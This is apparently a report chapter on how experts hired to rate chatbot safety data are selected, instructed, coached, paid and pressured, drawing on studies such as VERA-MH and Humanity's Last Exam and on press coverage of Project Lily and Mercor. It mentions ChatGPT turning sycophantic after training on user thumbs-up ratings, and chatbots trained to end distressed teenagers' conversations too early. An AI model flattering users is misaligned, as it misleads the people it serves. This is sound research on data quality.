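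*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) analysed DICES and seven other datasets. It modelled each rating as the sum of an average, the rater's harshness, the item's harmfulness and noise, then measured how much the unexplained variation in harshness shrank when the model included raters' demographics. The average reduction was 5.25 percent. Including the group of culturally similar countries each rater came from reduced the variation by 5.08 percent. For DICES, the reductions were 7.4 and 7.6 percent respectively. Both kinds of information improved predictions in six of the eight datasets, but about 95 percent of the variation in harshness remained. The paper also cites earlier research in which raters' individual moral values predicted safety labels better than demographics did.

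A small average difference between groups of raters can still decide individual cases. All five raters from countries with traditional values rated a comment that attacked the Roman Catholic Church as harmful, while none of the eight from countries with secular values did. Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four groups by their values and looked for items that just one group would probably consider unsafe. About 10 percent of items qualified in most of the datasets, but this fell to about 3 percent when they required a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5. Some groups had only three raters for an item, so chance probably accounts for part of the 10 percent.

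*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) found similarly modest differences in how people rated 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. But in simulations with panels of five, all-Black, all-Latino and all-South Asian panels each flagged as unsafe 24 to 28 images that panels of everyone else passed, or about 6 percent of the 450 images that might show bias.

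These results make it less likely that filtering by country or age alone would greatly change a safety dataset. But none of the studies tested whether CBT and psychodynamic clinicians rate chatbots differently, and a clinician's training could easily matter more than their age in judging how to answer a suicidal teenager.

### Comparing one pool with another

The best way to measure the combined effect of all the filters would be to give the same safety items to experts from several commercial vendors. No published study appears to have done this.

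*Whose View of Safety?* also has the nearest comparison between trained raters and the diverse crowd. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged the same images, and by majority vote they called 24 percent unsafe. They missed many of the biased images that the crowd considered harmful. Rastogi and colleagues didn't know the trained raters' demographics, so they couldn't tell whether training or background explained the gap. They had also chosen images that earlier raters disagreed about, and they counted the higher of each crowd member's two scores, for harm to themselves and harm to others. Both choices probably make the gap look larger than it would be on ordinary images.

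The choice of supplier can make a large difference even when the entry requirements are the same, as a study from outside safety shows. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey on two crowd-work sites, Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, and required American participants with an approval rate above 98 percent on both. The researchers' checks flagged 8 percent of the Prolific participants for using AI to answer, compared with 83.7 percent of those on Mechanical Turk. The study had only about 50 people from each site, and none was recruited as an expert.

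Comparing expert vendors would also require the same information about each vendor's raters. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, used annotators mainly from two outside providers and got different demographic data for different regions. A developer comparing vendors would have to specify in its contracts what rater information each vendor records.

### The case for a bigger network

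Vendors can reply that the alternatives recruit from narrower pools. Mercor advertises a network of more than 100,000 experts and says its AI matching helps it find the best candidates around the world. By contrast, *SAFE-Teen* involved ten clinicians. A university panel often consists of people the organisers know, and a developer's own contacts are likely to include many people who already advise technology companies. A small-town child psychologist without such connections has a better chance of reaching Mercor than of getting onto either panel.

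That advantage may well outweigh the effects of an awkward interview or a strict visa rule, but a larger pool has the same mix of views if it comes through the same filters. In the example, 46 percent of the pool holds view A whether 390 psychologists get through or 39,000. A vendor can use its size to choose a more balanced group, for instance by asking clinicians about their training and workplace and then recruiting enough of each kind. Saakyan and colleagues recommend something similar for culture. A vendor with thousands of clinicians could do this far more easily than a university, though the client would have to ask for it and accept a slower start.

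## How instructions, coaching and rubrics steer the judgment

Before a psychiatrist on a rating project gives her own opinion of a chatbot's reply, she usually reads a guide to the task, studies worked examples and rates practice items for which the vendor already has answers. A reviewer points out her mistakes. Once her ratings are close enough to the expected ones, she moves on to real tasks. If the client changes what it wants partway through the project, she gets a new version of the guide.

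At each of these steps, the vendor can correct a rater's misunderstanding or replace her opinion with the client's. Both bring her ratings closer to the answer key, so it is hard to tell from the finished data which one happened.

### From the guide to the first accepted task

Few instruction guides are public, but *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of how language models represent dangerous concepts, includes the manual its researchers gave to a data provider. Annotators saw a user's request and a single word, and decided whether the word itself was a harmful concept. The manual lists words for things that prevent harm, such as "hotline" and "rescue", which annotators had to score as harmless. Without the list, an annotator might have marked "hotline" as dangerous because it appeared beside a request about suicide. The list only clarifies the question, since the researchers were asking about the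 word itself.

Other instructions settle questions on which informed people disagree. Futurism describes safety guidelines from Surge AI that the magazine Inc. uncovered. The guidelines require a chatbot to refuse to explain how to break into an office building, but allow it to describe in general terms how people avoid security and look for unsecured entrances. A criminologist could reasonably draw that line elsewhere. Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research, so it may never have governed paid work.

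Vendors sometimes write, or help write, the rules that workers follow. In a testimonial on Surge AI's *Stellar Data* page, a customer credits the company with helping to design its tasks and guidelines. Business Insider obtained a Surge spreadsheet of websites that workers could and couldn't use while fine-tuning Anthropic's models. The New England Journal of Medicine was allowed and The New York Times was not, according to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*. Anthropic said that Surge had made the list without its involvement.

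A company can also use its guide to tell raters what to overlook. Google told people rating Bard, its chatbot at the time, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness, Fortune (2023) reported. Its guidelines gave a film's wrong release date as an example of a minor error. That seems reasonable for a film, but the same rule would be dangerous for a drug dose. Some manuals target a particular model's faults. At least seven confidential Google manuals that Scale AI left open to anyone with the link covered weaknesses such as Bard's trouble with complex questions, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

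*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of coaching clinicians. The study checked VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Six licensed clinicians with 8 to 21 years' experience completed training and calibration, and then three of them rated each of 90 simulated conversations on a 30-item form. After every 30 conversations, the researchers measured how well the clinicians agreed and gave them "high-level feedback". This keeps raters consistent with one another during a project, but the researchers' reactions to the first 30 conversations may also have influenced the ratings of the next 60.

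Changing the rules partway through a project causes a different problem. Suppose a client has received 4,000 of 10,000 comparisons when it decides that every reply to a distressed teenager must include a crisis number. A reward model trained on all 10,000 will learn a mixture of the old rule and the new one. To avoid this, the client would have to pay experts to redo the first 4,000.

### A test for clarification and substitution

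Coaching can help an expert apply her own judgment to the client's question, or it can lead her to record somebody else's. A vendor could tell which has happened by having her judge conversations that appear in neither the guide nor the practice set.

Before coaching, a psychologist reads 50 pairs of replies and from each pair picks the one she would want her patient to receive. Her choices match the client's rules in 30 pairs. After coaching, she reads 50 new pairs of similar difficulty and answers twice for each pair. She first gives her own choice with the guide closed, then the answer she would submit to the project. Her submitted answers match the rules in 46 pairs.

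If her own choices match in about 45, her opinion has changed, perhaps because she learned something relevant, such as that the chatbot can't contact a parent. If they still match in only 30, at least 16 of her submitted answers give the client's view rather than her own. Some misunderstandings are only about the form, as when she thought that 1 was the best score and 5 the worst. Correcting one of those brings her submitted answers into line with her own choices without changing those choices.

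A change in her own choices is harder to interpret because she may have absorbed the guide through repetition, so it matters whether she can object on record. The vendor could give her a box for comments such as "I followed the rule, but the other reply is safer because he has already tried the hotline", send these to the client with the labels, and not count them against her. If she then stops objecting and can explain why, she was probably persuaded, but her silence means very little if she never had a way to object. Annotators for *DANGERLENS* could enter SKIP and give a reason only when they couldn't judge an item or found it too distressing, and they had no similar way to object to a rule they thought was wrong.

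One weakness of the test is that an expert who suspects the vendor is grading her private choices will give the guide's answer both times, so an outside researcher should collect those choices. But the test would take each expert only a few hours, and no vendor appears to have published anything like it.

### Project Lily

The most detailed recent evidence about a developer's own instructions comes from a leak. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for 404 Media that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. Cox saw instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and some of the users' prompts.

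A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation, and summarises what they believe the user is asking for. They then rate and critique a set of ChatGPT responses. The dashboard doesn't show a username, but it sometimes shows a summary of what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI filters the conversations to remove personal information, and acknowledges that the filter misses some. When Cox asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company didn't answer, but it pointed to a help page after the story came out, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. Anthropic also uses human reviewers for users who have switched on the relevant setting.

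According to one of the guides, an excellent response understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users and agree with them) and to stop describing itself as if it were human. Contractors must escalate tasks that contain personal information or "potential safety concerns". The project is separate from OpenAI's reviews of chats in which users seem to be planning to hurt others.

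OpenAI therefore sets the standard, but contractors have some influence because they decide how to apply it, particularly when they summarize the user's request. If a user asks how many sleeping pills are too many, one contractor may write that the user wants safety information and another that the user may be planning an overdose. They will then prefer different replies, even though both are following the guide. The word "appropriately" also leaves them to decide how warm a reply should be.

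The escalation rule takes some of the hardest judgments away from contractors. One who used to work on a crisis line would have to escalate the conversations she understands best, and it is unclear who decides what a good reply to those would be. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a small team at OpenAI that reads disturbing messages and can't keep up with them, but there is no evidence that Lily's escalations go to that team.

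The rule about sycophancy is an example of substitution that probably improves the data. In spring 2025 OpenAI began training ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's later admission that this had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Many people like flattery, and contractors may too, so OpenAI has good reason to overrule the contractors. The fresh-item test can't show whose judgment is better, because it can only identify whose judgment a label records.

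### How much is left to the rater

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much raters decide for themselves. They define alignment discretion as the freedom that annotators, human or model, have in judging which output is better or safer. The idea comes from law, where judges decide cases that the written rules leave open.

They take a pair of responses and a list of principles, and ask for each principle which response follows it better, or whether there is no difference. The principles are in consensus if at least one favours a response and none favours the other. They conflict if two of them favour different responses, as when "Take an aspirin" is more helpful but "See a doctor" refers the user to an expert. The principles are indifferent if none favours either response.

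An annotator's discretion is arbitrary when their choice of response goes against the consensus. When two principles conflict, the researchers count how often the annotator sides with each and convert the counts into priority scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. The gap between two principles' scores predicts how often the annotator sides with each, using the same formula that reward models use for responses. The discrepancy between two annotators is the share of pairs of principles they rank in opposite orders.

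Buyl and colleagues applied this to two public safety datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, using 21 principles from an earlier project. GPT-4o judged which response followed each principle better. The principles conflicted in only 15 to 20 percent of pairs. In most of the others, they either favored the same response or favored neither, so no balancing was needed.

| Annotator | Went against consensus, HH / PKU | Discrepancy with people's priorities, HH / PKU |
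|---|---|---|
| People (overall preference) | 28.9% / 14.4% | – |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% / 13.6% | 14.3% / 15.9% |
| Llama-3 language model after RLHF | 67.3% / 50.3% | 71.2% / 51.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% / 6.9% | 36.6% / 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% / 0.93% | 35.1% / 25.1% |

The 28.9 percent figure is better evidence that labels depend on unwritten considerations than that people judged badly. Anthropic had largely let its crowd workers use their own intuitions about what was harmful, and the researchers applied the 21 principles afterwards. An annotator could therefore count as arbitrary because they were careless, because they cared about something that wasn't on the list, or because GPT-4o had misjudged a response. GPT-4o's own score was near zero mostly because it agreed with itself.

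The reward models learned people's priorities fairly well, but the language models trained with them did not. Llama-3's discrepancy on HH-RLHF was already 69.0 percent before that training, and the training did not reduce it. These were small models, and the researchers tested them by asking each to pick between two responses, so the results may not match how the models would reply to a user. Still, a developer can't assume that the finished chatbot will balance principles as an expert does just because the reward model has learned to.

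OpenAI gave the labellers who worked on InstructGPT less discretion. One of its four criteria for selecting them was how closely they agreed with OpenAI's researchers. This gave more discretion to the researchers, who had to use their own judgment on the same hard cases.

### Wording that changes the label

Small differences in the question can change the answer. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes, including a dress code and a set of rules about dogs in apartment buildings. For each code, they took 2,000 images or comments and collected 20 labels per item under each of two conditions. Some participants answered only factual questions, such as whether a dog was large, and the researchers counted a violation if any forbidden feature was present. Others read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

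Judging the listed features and judging the rule directly should have given the same results, because each rule depended only on those features. But people found fewer violations when they were asked directly whether an item broke the rule. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for dogs and school meals, and less than 8 for clothing and comments. For meals, 63 percent of the items that people disagreed about got significantly different labels. Telling the people who judged features what the questions were for didn't remove the difference.

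Rubric writers face the same choice. If a chatbot tells a teenager "that sounds a lot like anxiety", a psychologist might answer yes to "Does the reply contain a diagnosis?" and no to "Does the reply break the rule against diagnosing?" This experiment used crowd workers, and experts may be more consistent, but a vendor can't assume that the two questions will get the same answer.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately changed how people compared short drives in a game that awarded points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. They trained participants to compare drives either by the points earned or by how good the driver's decisions were, and people's preferences then closely followed the method they had learned. Changing only the wording of the question also had a significant effect, but only for some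 methods and settings. When the researchers asked participants to apply their training to a new task, one of the methods didn't transfer at all, perhaps because the participants were tired.

The researchers wanted raters to behave as the learning algorithm assumes they do, but said they weren't trying to change what people valued. Under those conditions, the answers raters submit can differ from the choices they would make privately. This may be harmless in a game where everyone knows the point values, but psychologists rating replies to a suicidal teenager have no agreed point values to refer back to.

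Automated judges are also sensitive to wording. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave the same model differently worded instructions with the same meaning. The model consistently rated more responses as harmful when the instructions called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when they called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". The study had no human labels for comparison, so it could not show which wording produced more accurate ratings.

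Differences in ordinary labelling projects are harder to attribute. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that when people relabelled prompts from an existing safety dataset, 27.5 percent switched between safe and unsafe. The annotators had changed as well as the instructions, so the switches can't all be attributed to the instructions. Classifiers trained on the new labels performed slightly better, which suggests that some of the changes were corrections.

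### How a rubric narrows a judgment

A rubric reduces this kind of variation by breaking a judgment into small questions. It also sets in advance which considerations count and how much.

Suppose a 15-year-old writes to a chatbot at midnight that everyone would be better off without her, and that she tried a crisis line once and it was useless. Reply A acknowledges that it must have been awful to reach out and get nothing back, asks whether she is thinking about killing herself tonight, and suggests waking her older sister. Reply B expresses sympathy for her pain, gives a number she can call or text, and urges her to tell a parent now. Both are defensible, since A takes her experience seriously and checks how much danger she is in, while B gives her a number she can use even if she closes the app.

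| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about suicidal thoughts | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gives a crisis line or emergency contact | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Responds to her bad experience with the crisis line | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Suggests a trusted adult to talk to tonight | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **11** | **7** | **6** |
| **Total if the crisis contact is worth 6 points** | **13** | **7** | **8** |

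A wins by a point if the crisis contact is worth 4, but B wins by a point if it is worth 6. The ranking reverses when that weight passes 5, the total for the two criteria that only A meets. Two psychologists could agree on every row and still disagree about which reply is better, and the rubric would not record their disagreement. Whoever sets the weight decides which reply wins, and that person may not be a clinician.

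A psychologist might also prefer A because it sounds like someone listening, or B because it is easier to take in, but the rubric gives no points for either quality. A model trained on this rubric would learn to meet all four criteria, perhaps by sending a long list of advice to a girl who can barely cope. Once someone notices this problem, the writer can fix the rubric. In VERA-MH, for example, giving resources in an overwhelming way counts as suboptimal.

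VERA-MH rates a chatbot on five dimensions, including whether it checks for suicidal thoughts and whether it guides the user to human care. The worst failing within a dimension, not a point total, decides that dimension's rating. If the conversation ended after one reply, A would probably get the worst rating on human care for offering no crisis resources, and B would get it on checking for suicidal thoughts. This rule prevents a chatbot from making up for a dangerous omission by being polite. But Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a disagreement about a single item can produce opposite ratings.

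### The case for tight instructions

Developers have good reasons to accept this loss of nuance. If 40 psychologists each apply their own standard, a chatbot trained on their ratings may treat similar teenagers differently for no reason anyone could explain. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) turned its rubric into a flow of up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, and reports that this made clinicians more consistent with each other and with the automated judge. The flow also lets a developer see which question a chatbot failed, which is more useful than a score alone.

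The consistency may depend on the coaching, though. All six clinicians in the validation study worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH. Bentley and colleagues say it is unknown whether the results would hold without intensive training and clarification along the way. Even with this coaching, the clinicians disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time.

A developer may also have legal duties that an expert can't waive. If the law requires a chatbot to refer suicidal users to a crisis service, a psychologist must fail a response that doesn't, even if she thinks a referral would end the conversation too early. A company is also entitled to decide that its chatbot won't act as a therapist, even if some therapists think it would do the job well. It can hire clinicians to apply that decision, just as a hospital can ask its doctors to follow a protocol.

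These are strong arguments for giving experts tight instructions, but a developer who does so can accurately describe the results only as company policy applied by experts. If a policy manager writes a rule and 40 psychologists follow it, their agreement mostly shows that they understood it. Publishing the rule would help, because outsiders could then argue with it. Belli and colleagues published their rubric and took comments for 60 days from clinicians, people with lived experience and others.

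A developer could justify saying "psychologists judged these replies to be safe" by running the fresh-item test and publishing how often the psychologists' own choices differed from the policy. The claim would be fair if their choices matched the policy in 45 pairs out of 50. With only 30 matches, the developer would have to explain why it had overruled the psychologists in the other 20.

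## How pay, deadlines and the demand for hard cases change the answers

An expert has to apply the client's rules in the time the vendor allows, and a reviewer then decides whether her work is good enough to keep her on the project. If careful work takes longer than the vendor will pay for, or an unusual answer could lose her the job, she has a reason to submit something other than her best judgment. Some projects also accept only questions that current models get wrong, which can reward experts for writing bad questions as well as hard ones.

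Reporters have described these conditions in detail, but no published study appears to have measured how vendors' pay or deadlines change safety labels. The closest evidence comes from a test of academic knowledge and from ratings by members of the public.

### Less time for more work

Nearly all of the workers in Dzieza's investigation said that as a project went on, managers asked for more, allowed less time and paid less. One retail expert had to think up requests for inventory dashboards that a model couldn't build properly. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Katya's third Mercor project paid $8 an hour less than her first for nearly the same work, and she also had to make the model fail, with no extra time. Mercor ended a project for Meta in which around 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour, then invited them back to do the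 same job for $16.

People in the industry told Dzieza why this happens. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry, for example, and orders chemistry data. It pauses the job to see how the data affects the model, then asks for something slightly different. The new tasks take longer than the vendor assumed when it set its price, so the vendor cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. Mercor could absorb some of these overruns, but that would lower its margin.

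The monitoring software, Insightful, makes the targets hard to ignore. It tracked Chris, a television writer, to the second. It could mark some of his time as unproductive, and Mercor could then deduct that time from his pay. If he stopped typing for a few minutes, it prompted him to say whether he had been working. He saw colleagues admit on Slack that they had gone over the target on a difficult task, and they were gone by the next day. He started switching the software off while he read instructions, and when he ran over the target, he finished the task unpaid.

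Unpaid work like this also distorts the vendor's records. If a task takes Chris five hours and he logs three and a half, his managers have evidence that the target is reasonable, and perhaps that they could lower it again.

Workers elsewhere describe similar insecurity. Surge AI's platform, Data Annotation Tech, often removes people without telling them, and they find out when their task list is empty. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, according to Longreads. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists time pressure, unpaid training and unclear evaluation metrics among the problems US data workers face. *digital boss* (Salomons, 2026) describes simpler work, such as matching images, on a system that reassigned a task if the worker ran out of time. Salomons, who had supervised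 staff in government, where accuracy mattered more than deadlines, called the time limits "a crazy reverse incentive".

Mercor told Dzieza that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time", and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. It also told Fowler's publisher that it tries to give as much notice as possible. Some workers do well, including a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Workers who joined Mercor early in its recruitment drive reported better pay than elsewhere and human supervisors who could answer questions.

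Unhappy workers may be more willing to talk to a reporter, and Dzieza doesn't describe any clinicians working on safety data. Mercor's adolescent mental health project pays much better than $16 an hour, and it is unclear whether it sets a time target for each conversation.

### How pressure could change a rating

Suppose a psychologist earns $100 an hour to rate long conversations between teenagers and a chatbot. She needs 30 minutes to read one properly, but the vendor pays for only 20, so she gets $33 per conversation. Her real rate falls to $67 an hour if she works the extra ten minutes unpaid, but stays at $100 if she skims to finish in 20.

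In one conversation, the only sign of danger comes early, when a teenager mentions giving away his guitar. The chatbot misses this and replies about music. A psychologist who is skimming may miss it too and label the reply safe. Her mistake is easy to overlook because the chatbot made the same one. A reward model trained on her label learns to rate such replies as safe.

A shorter time limit won't always cause mistakes like this. People get faster with practice, and the first target may have been generous. Paying by the hour with no cap would also reward working slowly. But a vendor can easily measure the time saved, while it would need another careful clinician to discover that the psychologist had missed the guitar.

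Paying by the task rewards speed even more directly. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalist who annotated data for Invisible Technologies says she earned more when she completed more tasks. Paid this way, the psychologist would earn 50 percent more per hour by finishing in 20 minutes instead of 30.

Fear of removal could make ratings more cautious. The psychologist might prefer a reply that keeps a distressed teenager talking over one that gives a crisis number and stops, but think a reviewer would reject her preferred reply 4 percent of the time and the other 1 percent of the time. Giving her real opinion would then raise her risk of rejection by 3 percentage points. If she believes each rejection carries a 50 percent chance of removal from a project that would otherwise pay her another $2,000, her real opinion would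 cost her an average of 3 percent × 50 percent × $2,000, or $30, almost as much as the $33 she earns for the task.

Few people would do this calculation, but they can choose the cautious answer without it. If many psychologists choose the crisis number for this reason, the developer will train a chatbot that ends conversations too early and will believe that clinicians wanted this.

Experts can also learn to copy what reviewers accept. When Chris and his colleagues asked their managers for guidance, they might get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes with the caption "Use your judgment". Chris believed he would lose the job if his judgment was wrong. It is sensible for someone in that position to submit answers like the ones that were accepted before. The experts' answers then become more alike, and a developer that measures agreement will think the data has improved. Coaching can have the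 same effect, but it teaches a rule that someone has chosen, whereas copying accepted answers can turn a few reviewers' habits into the rule without anyone at the client knowing.

Secrecy also makes independent judgment harder. Contracts forbid workers who discover the client's name from telling anyone, even their colleagues. A psychologist who doesn't know whether a chatbot is for teenagers or therapists may apply the wrong standard. Clinicians normally ask colleagues for advice about difficult patients, but Mercor's agreement lets them describe their rating work only in general terms.

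A vendor could measure the effect of deadlines fairly cheaply. It could randomly give 30 clinicians 10, 20 or 30 minutes for each of the same 20 conversations, some containing a planted sign of danger like the guitar. This would take about 200 hours and cost $20,000 at $100 an hour. The vendor would learn how many signs clinicians miss at each time limit, and a developer could then decide whether the time saved was worth the additional misses.

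### Experts who use a chatbot

When the retail expert's target fell to three and a half hours, she turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a request they couldn't answer. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if so, to make it sound more human. The client therefore received a request that chatbots had helped to write, although it was paying for her knowledge of retail.

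Vendors forbid contractors from using AI to do this work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for it. Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents. According to one document, the projects can include more than ten thousand people. One contractor said that people use AI "all the time" and that vendors had caught many of them. Another admitted using it and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Nobody has published how often this happens, so the share of data affected is unknown.

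The documents tell contractors who review other people's work not to use GPTZero or any other AI detection tool, because such tools are unreliable. Instead, reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and work finished suspiciously fast, and they should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They must not explain their suspicions to the contractor they suspect, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Reviewers also can't use AI in their own work, including Grammarly and machine translation.

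Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse and immediately removes experts when it confirms they have used AI. These statements are compatible with the ban on detection tools, because Mercor can run checks that it doesn't let individual reviewers run.

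The ban is reasonable if the tools often flag innocent people, but human reviewers make mistakes too. A psychiatrist who writes tidy prose and works quickly may look guilty, and she can't defend herself properly if nobody tells her what looked wrong. She might respond by writing less clearly or waiting before she submits, neither of which would improve her judgment.

A reviewer can examine written work, but a clinician who only chooses between two replies leaves no prose to check. She can paste both replies into a chatbot and submit the chatbot's answer as her own. This is especially damaging when researchers use clinicians' ratings to check an automated judge. Suppose clinicians' own ratings would match the judge's 70 percent of the time, and a chatbot's would match 95 percent. If the clinicians secretly take a fifth of their ratings from the chatbot, measured agreement rises to 75 percent.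 The judge appears more clinically sound because the researchers have partly compared one language model with another.

Cox also spoke to a contractor for various AI companies who admitted giving careless or deliberately bad ratings.

### Paying for questions that models get wrong

Developers want hard cases because a model learns little from a task it can already do, and a test that every model passes can't show which is best. Vendors therefore ask experts to write "stumpers", the workers' term for requests that make a current model fail.

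Stumpers get harder to write as models improve. A linguist told Dzieza that he had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to manage one, because the model could find the right papers on even obscure theories and languages. An expert in his position can keep searching for a real weakness, possibly without pay. But a vague question or a wrong reference answer will also make the model appear to fail. The expert may not notice the flaw, because the model's apparent failure seems to confirm that the question is hard.

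The best measurements of this problem come from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety built it with Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions supplied the questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

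Experts had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question could go forward only if the models got it wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the experts improve their questions, and the final set was chosen in a second round of review. But the reviewers didn't have to fully verify the answers.

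Testing questions on the models removes easy ones but tends to keep those with wrong answer keys. If a model answers such a question correctly, the organisers record a failure and the question goes through. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 stumped the models. If 5 percent of the attempts had wrong answer keys, and the models never happened to give the same wrong answers, all 3,500 would have passed and made up 27 percent of the questions sent to human reviewers. With a 2 percent error rate, the share would still have been 11 percent. The reviewers therefore needed to check the answers especially carefully. They presumably caught some of the errors, though the actual error rate among the attempts is unknown.

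FutureHouse, a research group that builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, later examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that published research contradicted 29 percent of the answers (±3.7 percentage points). The organisers' own check put the figure at 18 percent, or 25 percent under a stricter rule. Published papers can be wrong, and specialists may disagree about an answer, so none of these figures is an exact count of errors. But even 18 percent is high for a test that people use to compare models whose scores differ by a few points.

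*HLE-Verified* (February 2026) was a larger check, in which Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba had experts and AI models review all 2,500 questions. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the written explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and many of the uncertain questions needed expertise the team lacked. The 73 percent of questions that were revised or left uncertain therefore can't all be counted as having wrong answers.

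One of the questions they corrected shows how the original filter could go wrong. It concerned a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one determines how much of it to accept. The task was to give the expected acceptance rate if both were the same model. In theory the rate is exactly 1, but the answer key had a lower figure because of tiny differences in how computer hardware does the arithmetic. A model that reasoned correctly would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question get into the test.

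After the revisions, models' scores on the text-only questions typically rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. GPT-5.2 went from 33 to 43 percent overall, and from 14 to 52 percent on questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the question or the answer. The gains may be slightly inflated because the team used models' answers to help find suspicious questions. This made the team more likely to notice an error when a model had the right answer than when the models were wrong too.

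Humanity's Last Exam measures knowledge, and its organisers excluded open-ended questions and anything about weapons of mass destruction, so its error rates can't be used to estimate those of a safety test. The safety tests most like it come from red teaming, where people try to make a model misbehave. Scale AI offers red teaming as a service, and people provoked a chatbot in this way for the DICES dataset. Red teaming has no answer key, so someone has to decide whether a reply was harmful. If testers make that decision themselves and get a bonus for each harmful reply, they earn as much for labelling a harmless reply as harmful as they do for finding a real failure.

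DICES is partly protected from the problem because dozens of people rated each conversation. *SAFE-Teen* and VERA-MH largely avoid it because their researchers score simulated conversations however well the chatbot does. It is unclear whether any published safety test combines all the features of Humanity's Last Exam, including prizes, a requirement that models fail and incomplete checking.

A test made from one model's failures can also be unfair to that model. Suppose two chatbots are equally safe, but the testers kept only conversations in which the first one failed. The first will do badly on the finished test because it was selected that way, while the second will fail only where it shares the first one's weaknesses. A buyer comparing their scores would wrongly conclude that the second was safer.

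### One rater, two answers

People don't always give the same answer twice, even without a deadline or a bonus. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one person had rated two very similar items in either of two public datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' replies, and PluriHarms, in which they rated how harmful a prompt was on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

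By this definition, 20 percent of pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 36 percent in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56 percent of their own pairs. This is much higher than the overall rate because the median counts each rater equally, however many pairs they rated.

Some of the PRISM inconsistencies hardly matter. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. People have no reason to hold a stable opinion about such a reply. Of 44 cases where someone had given clearly different scores to identical content, the researchers put 25 in this category. Another 14 involved questions that people could reasonably see in more than one way, such as whether a neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model was balanced or evasive.

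The PluriHarms results are more worrying for safety work, although the 36 percent overstates the problem. The comparison used only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a gap between the scores could be correct. In the other three pairs, the two prompts had the same meaning in different words. A person's scores for these pairs differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of cases, and by more than 30 points in 17 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring its alarms, but 0 to a differently worded request to raise the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

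Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. A developer that trained a safety classifier on the filtered data would therefore teach it to block different things.

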